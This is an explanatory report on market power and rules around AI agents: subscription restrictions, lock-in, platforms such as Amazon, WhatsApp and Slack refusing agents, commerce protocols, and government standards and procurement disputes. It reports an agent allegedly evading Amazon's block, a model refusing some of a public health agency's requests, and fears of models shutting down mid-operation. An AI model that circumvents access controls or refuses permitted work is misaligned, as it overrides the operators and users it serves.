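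Claude Code has a large price advantage over tools that can't use a Claude subscription. A developer who uses $1,000 worth of Claude a month can pay $200 with Claude Code or $1,000 with one of those tools. The other tool would have to be worth $800 a month more to that developer. Anthropic can therefore influence which tool people use with Claude, even though both tools support MCP.

OpenCode responded within days by launching its own $200 plan and announcing that it would work with OpenAI to let customers use their Codex subscriptions. Google, by contrast, began blocking similar use of Gemini subscriptions in February, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog.

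Anthropic then changed its policy several times. In April it stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw and other outside agents. VentureBeat's explanation is that Anthropic's own tools are cheaper to serve because they are designed to reuse text the model has already processed. In May the company said it would allow outside agents again from 15 June, but their usage would draw on a separate monthly credit at its full rates. Many replies to the announcement were angry, and some people said they were moving to Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

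Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says use through outside apps still counts towards normal subscription limits, and that several plans gained extra credits in October. This may apply only to apps built with Anthropic's development kit. In July a developer wrote in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that OpenCode still couldn't use a Claude subscription and that users of another agent, Pi, had to pay for each token.

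OpenAI has restricted access as well. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the final day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explains that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor already had an alternative in Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business.

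These companies could impose their terms because they owned models that customers wanted, and sometimes because compute was scarce. This is a fairly direct way for AI capital to affect how people work. But each company's rules applied only to customers of its own models, and a competitor could gain by offering better terms, as OpenAI did with OpenCode. Customers would face a greater risk if all the leading suppliers adopted the same restrictions.

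### Convenience or lock-in?

A firm is locked in when it stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much, rather than because the product is better. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for a coding agent, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. To switch, the firm must retest 60 sets of instructions. At half a day each and $600 a day, this costs $18,000. Spread over two years, that is $750 a month, so the current supplier could raise its price by up to 7.5% before switching would save the firm money. If shared formats cut the testing from 30 days to ten, the limit would fall to 2.5%.

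Now suppose the current agent is also worth $2,000 a month more to the firm than the rival's. The supplier could charge for that too, but only until the rival caught up. Because the leading AI model changes often, this advantage may not last long.

A large market share can result from lock-in or from customers preferring the product. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research by academics at MIT and Georgia Tech that gives closed models about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, noting that a change to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 service forced hundreds of applications into costly migrations. But many customers may choose closed models because they have usually been better. The revenue share also excludes free use of open models.

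Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies for *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*. All 20 said that a system using only function calling needs repeated changes to work with different model platforms, and 80% said MCP reduced development work in the long run. One developer said switching models by hand after a fault took about ten minutes.

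The ten-minute figure is one person's estimate for a system that already had another model available. Choosing a new supplier, renegotiating a contract and retesting everything would take much longer. The study also included only people who worked with MCP, so it leaves out firms that tried the protocol and gave up. Many participants had to write adapters because frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph and Google's ADK, define tools in different ways. A firm can therefore use an open protocol and still depend on its agent framework.

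Cursor and Perplexity built businesses on models from different suppliers, and services such as OpenRouter let developers switch between models. These examples show that switching is technically possible, but not how often firms do it. Sales figures don't show this either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues both grew quickly into 2026, so many customers were probably adding a second supplier or spending more, rather than leaving the first.

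The coding tools provide the most direct evidence, because their suppliers' terms suddenly got worse. Windsurf offered Gemini and OpenCode turned to OpenAI, so neither depended entirely on Anthropic. But Windsurf couldn't find enough Claude capacity elsewhere at short notice. Both companies also specialised in connecting to different models, and an insurer that had built its claims process around one supplier's hosted agent, memory and approval settings would probably find it much harder to leave.

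## Who can refuse AI companies' terms?

A company can turn away AI agents if it owns something their users need, such as a shop, a messaging service or a store of business records. Amazon, Meta and Salesforce have each done so since 2025. But Perplexity allegedly got past Amazon's technical barrier within a day, and the European Commission ordered Meta to restore its rivals' access. In online shopping, retailers and card networks have kept most of their rules, while OpenAI has largely given up taking payments inside ChatGPT.

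### Amazon's shop

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can search Amazon, compare products and place orders from the user's account. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and told Perplexity that it had no permission to use Comet's assistant in the store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier.

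Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. The customers' permission did not change her conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

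Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeal depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the user's computer to carry out on Amazon's site. On the evidence so far, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. An agent that runs in its maker's data centre might not get the same protection.

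The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). But they left Amazon free to sue under contract law. They said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

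Amazon asked the court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that website owners are best placed to protect the public from agents that misbehave. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. After that filing, the district court still had to decide whether Perplexity was liable for anything.

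Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

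Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. An agent sent to buy a charger has no reason to look at sponsored products. Amazon is also building its own shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that one of them, Buy for Me, can complete purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app.

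### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta controls. Several AI companies used it to let people message an assistant as they would a friend. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from this interface, leaving Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about its own orders.

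*EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (The News International, 2026) reports that the makers of two small assistants, Poke and the French start-up Agentik, complained to the European Commission along with a Spanish rival. The Commission opened an investigation in December under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Italy's competition authority acted against the policy separately, and Brazil's opened a case in January 2026.

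Meta let rival assistants return in Europe on 4 March 2026, but for a fee. The Commission preliminarily found that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Even a modest fee could do this, because most people use chatbots for free. At an illustrative five cents per reply, an assistant that sends someone 200 replies a month would owe Meta $10 a month for that user.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives its provisional view that WhatsApp has been dominant in European consumer messaging since at least January 2023, and that Meta refused rivals access to infrastructure it had previously opened to them. The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because it feared that rivals could suffer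 lasting harm in the meantime. It had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against Broadcom.

If Meta disobeys the European Commission's order to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that European businesses pay for. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. In its full decision, published later, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

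Meta's objection is partly right, because OpenAI can reach people through its own popular app. A start-up like Poke needs WhatsApp much more, since people can try its assistant there without installing anything.

### Slack and its customers' messages

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, also owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Many companies use Slack as the system of record for internal discussions, where staff can check what a team agreed and when. On 29 May 2025, Slack changed the terms on which outside developers can use this data. It banned bulk exports and the use of messages to train large language models. It also limited many commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request for message history per minute, returning at most 15 messages.

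At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages. A tool that a customer built for itself could still request up to 1,000 messages at a time, at least 50 times a minute, and finish in 20 minutes. The restriction therefore mainly affected companies that sell software to Slack's customers. One was Glean, which builds a searchable index of a firm's documents and messages so that employees can ask an AI system about them. The Information reported in June 2025 that Glean had warned its customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data.

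Salesforce didn't need a court's help because developers have to accept Slack's terms before they can connect. In October 2025 Slack announced a new search interface and a server for MCP, Anthropic's protocol. These let approved AI applications look up messages when a user asks a question, but an AI company has to go back to Slack for each search instead of keeping its own copy. Slack could still decide what Anthropic's models read, even though it had adopted Anthropic's protocol.

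### Customers or AI capital?

All three companies that refused access also invest in AI. Amazon and Meta are among the largest owners of AI compute. Salesforce has much less, but it sells AI agents and its investment arm has backed Anthropic. None of these cases shows whether a company without AI capital could refuse.

Meta's experience shows that a lot of AI capital isn't enough to get an agent into someone else's service. Meta kept OpenAI out of WhatsApp in much of the world, although OpenAI used more compute than Meta's own AI lab. Less than a year later, Amazon kept Meta out of its shop. Meta had plenty of chips and money both times. It could set the terms on WhatsApp because it owned the service, but it had to look for customers elsewhere when Amazon refused it.

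Whether an owner can afford to refuse depends largely on what its customers do next. Suppose a shop makes $10 on each order, plus $3 from advertisements if the customer browses its own site. An outside agent brings it 1,000 orders a month, worth $10,000. If the shop blocks the agent and a share r of those customers come to its site instead, it makes

1,000 × r × $13

A shop makes more money by blocking the agent if r, the share of customers it keeps, is above 10/13, or about 77%. A shop as popular as Amazon might keep 90% and make $11,700. A little-known shop that kept 30% would make only $3,900, so it would probably have to accept the agent's terms. Amazon's AI capital may also help it keep customers, because those who like shopping with an agent can use Amazon's. But a retailer with loyal customers and no AI investments could also be above the threshold.

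### How an agent buys something

Most shops want to sell through agents if the terms are good enough, and several groups of companies have written rules for this. Suppose someone asks an agent for running shoes in size 9 for under $100. The purchase has four steps:

1. The agent searches product data from different shops and finds a pair for $90.
2. The customer approves this purchase, or has already told the agent that it may buy anything within certain limits.
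3. The agent gives the shop a token, which stands in for the card number and works only for a restricted purpose. The shop's payment company uses it to charge the card.
4. If the wrong shoes arrive, the customer asks the shop for a refund. If the shop refuses, the customer can ask the bank to reverse the payment.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. A shop sends OpenAI a list of its products in a set format. When a customer picks one, ChatGPT sends the shop's server a request to open a checkout, and the server returns the price, tax and delivery options. Once the customer confirms, ChatGPT passes on a payment token that is valid only for that shop, up to a certain amount and for a limited time. The shop can decline the order. If it accepts, it takes the payment through its own payment company and handles any returns.

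Google developed its Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and released it in January 2026. Each shop publishes a file listing what its systems can do, such as checkout or order tracking, and an agent uses the functions that it also supports. Payments can go through Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which creates digitally signed records of what the customer agreed to. Customers sign a record of the exact item and price if they approve a purchase on the spot, or sign limits in advance if they want the agent to buy later.

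The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents and protecting payments. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent adds a digital signature to its requests, which helps shops distinguish it from malicious programs. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues them tokens. Both networks' existing rules for reversing card payments still apply when an agent does the shopping.

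| Step | OpenAI and Stripe | Google and its retail partners | Visa and Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a product | OpenAI set the format for product lists and ranks the results in ChatGPT | Google and the retailers wrote the rules for describing a shop's functions; Google ranks results in its own products | No rules |
| Authorising the agent | The customer approves each order in ChatGPT | Google wrote the rules for signed records of a purchase or its limits | Each network decides which agents to approve |
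| Paying | Stripe's restricted token, charged through the shop's payment company | Cards and other methods | The networks' own tokens and card rules |
| Settling disputes | The shop handles returns; card rules cover reversed payments | The same, with the signed record as evidence | The networks write the rules for reversed payments |
| Early adopters | Etsy, Walmart and some Shopify sellers | The five retail partners, with support from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe | Microsoft worked with both networks |

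Many companies support more than one protocol. Etsy and Walmart sold goods under OpenAI's protocol and helped write Google's. Stripe helped write OpenAI's and then endorsed Google's. This makes sense if supporting a second protocol costs little compared with losing sales. As with A2A, lists of supporters don't show how much each protocol is used, so it is hard to say which is winning.

The AI companies have written the least about disputes. Suppose the agent orders size 8 shoes by mistake. If the customer approved a signed order for size 8, the shop has good evidence that it sent the right shoes. If the customer signed only limits that specified size 9, the same kind of record supports the customer. Google designed the record, but the shop, the bank and the card network decide who bears the loss.

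### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched its protocol together with Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants. Shops paid a small fee on each purchase, so OpenAI could earn money from coordinating sales as well as from its models.

Few Shopify merchants ever joined Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI began letting shops use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart, one of the largest retailers to try Instant Checkout, said shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its site. A shop with results like that has little reason to pay OpenAI a fee.

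ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Instant Checkout began, far more than any retailer needed to make the experiment worthwhile. But as with ChatGPT plugins, people preferred to leave ChatGPT to finish their tasks. Poor sales may have been enough to end the product, so it isn't clear that retailers defeated it by refusing to cooperate.

The product could still return in another form. After OpenAI and Amazon became partners in 2026, an analyst at the research firm Forrester speculated in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* that the product might become a button for buying from Amazon, with Amazon handling the checkout. If TechSpot is right that Amazon plans to block OpenAI's agents, even a partnership doesn't guarantee them access to Amazon's shop.

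### Can agents get around a refusal?

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that refusals like these will become much less effective. Companies have kept rivals out partly because connecting two systems took a lot of programming, and partly by declining to offer an interface for software. AI agents weaken both barriers. They can write adapters cheaply, as Klein and Wieczorek also argue, and they can use a website as a person does, by reading the page, clicking buttons and filling in forms. A sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, so a company can't easily block agents without also inconveniencing its customers.

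Marro and Torr's best evidence is progress on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. The top score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, while people score 78.24%. An agent at the January level would still fail more than one task in four, but newer agents are probably better. Marro and Torr expect such agents to bring about "universal interoperability", which would reduce lock-in because customers could use several services at once or take their data with them when they leave.

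Marro and Torr also accept that companies will resist. Many terms of service prohibit automated access, and the internet company Cloudflare has a system that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. They think tools that connect services should pay the same fees and obey the same rate limits and contracts as human developers. This position is sensible, but it undercuts much of their argument, because an agent that followed it would have to obey Slack's limits and stay out of Amazon's shop if the terms required it.

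The Amazon case supports them on the technology. If the complaint is right, Perplexity took less than a day to get past Amazon's barrier. The appeals court then made anti-hacking law a weaker defence, at least against agents that work through the user's computer. But Amazon can put pressure on its customers, who have agreed to its conditions. Someone who risks losing an account with years of orders and saved addresses may decide not to use the agent.

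Their argument fits WhatsApp less well. An agent could open WhatsApp on a user's computer and read or send messages there, but Poke and OpenAI wanted anyone on WhatsApp to be able to contact their assistants. That required accounts that could talk to large numbers of people, and Meta can close such accounts however well the software imitates a person. Poke and OpenAI regained access because the Commission ordered Meta to admit them.

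An agent could technically read Slack messages faster than the official interface allows. At 50 messages every five seconds, it would read a million in about 28 hours, while an app under the new limit would take 46 days. But Glean sells to businesses, and few of them would buy a product that copied their messages in breach of Slack's terms. Their lawyers read contracts, and their administrators control which software may use an employee's account.

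Agents that could ignore every refusal might also make large AI companies more powerful. Marro and Torr warn that lock-in could move to the agents, since a company with a very popular agent could bargain hard with shops and favour those that paid it. A shop that couldn't block that agent would have less bargaining power.

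## Do governments follow these standards or set them?

Governments mostly leave the technical protocols for AI agents to companies, but they make binding rules about who may sell agents, who may buy them and which systems must give them access. The American standards agency supports protocols that industry writes, while the European Union can order large platforms to open their systems to rival assistants. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk and moved to other suppliers, which few other governments could have done so easily.

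### Five ways to make a rule

A state can publish an official standard, put conditions in its own contracts, require companies to open their systems, use competition law against companies that shut rivals out, or control exports. These methods vary a lot in legal force.

| Method | Current example | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official standards | The US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Guidance and drafts, but no protocol |
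| Procurement terms | The US government's contract clause for AI | Binds suppliers whose contracts contain it | In effect since 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking |
| Interoperability duties | EU proceedings on opening Android to rival AI services | Binding law, with fines | Opened in January 2026 |
| Competition law | The EU order readmitting rival assistants to WhatsApp | Binding, with fines | Interim order from June 2026 |
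| Export control | China's draft list of 23 AI technologies | Not yet final, but exporters must already register | Proposed in October 2026 |

The American contract clause shows how a government and its suppliers can both shape a rule. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, proposed the clause in March 2026. It would have taken precedence over a supplier's own licence terms, as the law firm Crowell explained in *AI for Government* (2026). The draft would also have banned AI components made or controlled by non-American entities. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, opposed that ban.

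GSA published a softer version in June. It backed away from demanding a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and promised suppliers written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause (Crowell, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the clause, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA issued the final language in October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The government wrote the rule, but suppliers got the government to drop or soften some of its demands.

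### What the American standards agency has done

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't regulate AI companies. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to help industry develop standards and help the United States lead international standards bodies, to support community-written open-source protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. For the first two, NIST expects others to write most of the rules. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the initiative as partly a response to China. If so, NIST has little reason to compete with American companies' protocols.

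NIST has mostly asked questions and given advice so far. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a request for information on securing agents, listening sessions and a concept paper on agent identity, all with deadlines in March or April. The concept paper named MCP among the existing standards a demonstration project might use. NIST staff have since published two blog posts on identity, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them. Comments close on 18 December, and NIST intends the catalogue to inform later standards.

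The most practical guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It gives companies that train or test very capable AI agents ten voluntary practices for handling cases in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. They include monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

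None of this specifies how an agent should call a tool or pass a task to another agent. NIST is mainly endorsing industry's work and adding advice on security. It has also joined the Agentic AI Foundation, but without a vote.

Since 1996, American law has required federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. Under the government's guidance, these bodies should balance different interests, work by consensus and hear appeals. MCP's governance may not meet that description, because its two lead maintainers can veto any change and users have no formal way to appeal. Agencies could still adopt MCP, since the guidance also allows them to use other private standards.

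NIST has had more influence when other agencies made its choices compulsory. In 2000, after an open competition, it selected an encryption method by two Belgian cryptographers for the Advanced Encryption Standard. Federal agencies had to use approved encryption, and the standard spread to software around the world. NIST could have similar influence over AI agents if it chose one way for an agent to prove whom it works for and federal buyers then required it. Pillsbury thinks institutions that get involved early may shape the initiative's standards before those standards influence procurement. That would favour companies that can spare engineers, as in the standards committees that Weiss and Sirbu studied.

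### Europe's duty to open up

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. A gatekeeper with a designated operating system must give other companies free access to the same features that its own services use. For AI agents, this access can matter more than the quality of the model. If Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase, read an Android phone's screen and press buttons in other apps, and a rival assistant can do none of these, the rival can't book a taxi even if its model is better.

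In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It also began to specify how Google must share search data, including whether makers of AI chatbots can have it. The Act allows six months for such decisions. In 2025 the Commission used the same procedure to tell Apple how to make iPhones work better with other companies' watches and headphones, and Apple challenged that decision in court. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

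The Commission has more power here over access than over protocols. It can decide which features Google must open and to whom, but Google still designs Android and knows far more about how it works. As with the cloud-switching rules, equal access may be much harder to engineer than to require by law.

The duty also applies to the owner of the operating system, not the owner of the model. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users but no operating system that the Commission has designated, so it doesn't have to open ChatGPT to rival toolmakers on these terms. But the Commission can also designate virtual assistants under the Act. If a general chatbot counts as one, the EU could extend the duty to ChatGPT or Claude without a new law. That would address one of the main weaknesses of open protocols, which is that the owner of the orchestrator can favour its own tools.

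The Act separately requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services. But that duty covers communication between people, and the Commission relied on competition law when Meta shut out rival assistants.

### Can a supplier set terms for the Pentagon?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But these limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

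Anthropic's ordinary commercial models gave it more practical control. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that one of these models refused some of its requests. The agency had not agreed to any special limits on its work, but Anthropic's general limits still affected it. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. The dispute then moved quickly:

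- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
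- **27 February:** President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department argued that elected and appointed officials decide how to fight within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, supports the department because he thinks a supplier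 of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over some lawful uses.

The courts have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

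On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the department's fear that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

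For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from contracts that the surviving designation covers. Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order that would have stopped contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the courts had resolved their dispute. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, including OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. Moving a military's classified systems in about seven months is fast, but for much of that time the department still depended partly on a supplier it called a security risk.

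Anthropic could therefore refuse the state's terms but could not make the state accept Anthropic's, probably mainly because other good suppliers were willing to sell. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to cooperate. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he seriously considered forcing a company to cooperate, but he never carried out the threat, and it is unclear whether the courts would have allowed it.

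The government also had leverage that ordinary customers lack. A private company that disliked Anthropic's terms could cancel its own contract, but it couldn't tell thousands of other companies to do the same. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic said the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, mainly because they would have affected its business with defence contractors and other customers.

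The dispute is weaker evidence about protocols. It concerned how the Pentagon could use a model, whereas anyone can use MCP without buying anything from Anthropic. A military that moves from Claude to ChatGPT can keep its MCP servers, though it has to test them again.

### China's protocols and export controls

Chinese companies use foreign protocols and also write their own. Huawei has built A2A into its phone assistant. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that Chinese developers started, lets agents find each other and prove their identity without a central registry. In January 2026 Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay, introduced a protocol for shopping through agents. It serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's and Google's commerce protocols, but for Chinese shops and payment systems.

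The Chinese state has stronger powers over standards than NIST because it can make a national standard mandatory. It did this with rules for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. It can also offer a large home market to whoever writes the rules. The government's "AI Plus" plan aims for over 70% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. A compulsory Chinese protocol could therefore gain many users even if nobody abroad adopted it.

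Such a split would probably be manageable. Supporting two protocols takes about twice the work of supporting one, and AI can now do much of that work. Incompatible rules on identity or data would be harder to overcome, because an adapter can't authorize a foreign agent to do what the law forbids.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies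 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

A published protocol would fall outside these controls, so they probably wouldn't stop a Chinese standard from spreading. But they could affect who runs Chinese agents. Suppose a bank in Indonesia wants an agent built on a restricted model that its Chinese developer hasn't released. The developer would need permission to install the model in the bank's data centre, but it could serve the bank from China over the internet. The draft would push foreign customers towards hosted agents, which are the hardest kind to leave.

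The United States may also restrict this trade. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. This is only a recommendation, and Democrats will control the House from January. A ban would cover models but not protocols, so a contractor could replace a Chinese model and keep its MCP connections.

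Even a ban limited to federal work could affect what other customers get. Suppose a toolmaker saves $3 million a year by using a Chinese model, and federal work accounts for a fifth of its use. If it keeps the Chinese model for everyone else, it still saves $2.4 million. If maintaining two versions costs $1 million a year, the company will probably keep both. If it costs $3 million and the company wants to keep the federal work, it is better off moving all its customers to an American model. The government would then have set a rule for buyers who never agreed to it, much as a large company can set a de facto standard.

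### What can smaller states do?

Gondauri and Batiashvili worry that economies like Georgia's will have to use AI tools with no say in the rules. Such countries still have some choices, but none gives them the Pentagon's bargaining power. A government that spent $20 million a year on Claude would provide about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, so it couldn't expect to rewrite the contract by threatening to leave.

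A government can still buy carefully by requiring suppliers to support open protocols and to let it export its data, instructions and records. It can also keep a second supplier ready, which Michael wished the Pentagon had done. Suppose this costs a government $500,000 a year in testing, and suddenly losing its only supplier would cost it $20 million. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of such a loss is above 2.5% a year. Several small countries could buy together to get better terms, but they would first have to agree on what they want.

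Joining a standards body costs much less than building a model. In the international committee that writes formal AI standards, each participating country has one vote, so Estonia's counts as much as America's. But formal standards often take about three years, while MCP went from its first release to a major redesign in twenty months. A small state may have more influence by paying a few good engineers to work on MCP. They could in time become maintainers and, like the Belgian cryptographers, might not need a large country behind them.

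Public compute and open models cost more but give a country more independence. Switzerland has tried both. In September 2025, two of its universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using text in over 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Anyone can download the model, inspect how they made it and use it commercially.

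Swiss public bodies would still have Apertus if every foreign supplier cut them off. They can also decide what the model refuses to do, which neither the Pentagon nor the American public health agency could do with Claude. For translating official documents or searching public records, this access and control may be more useful than having the best model.

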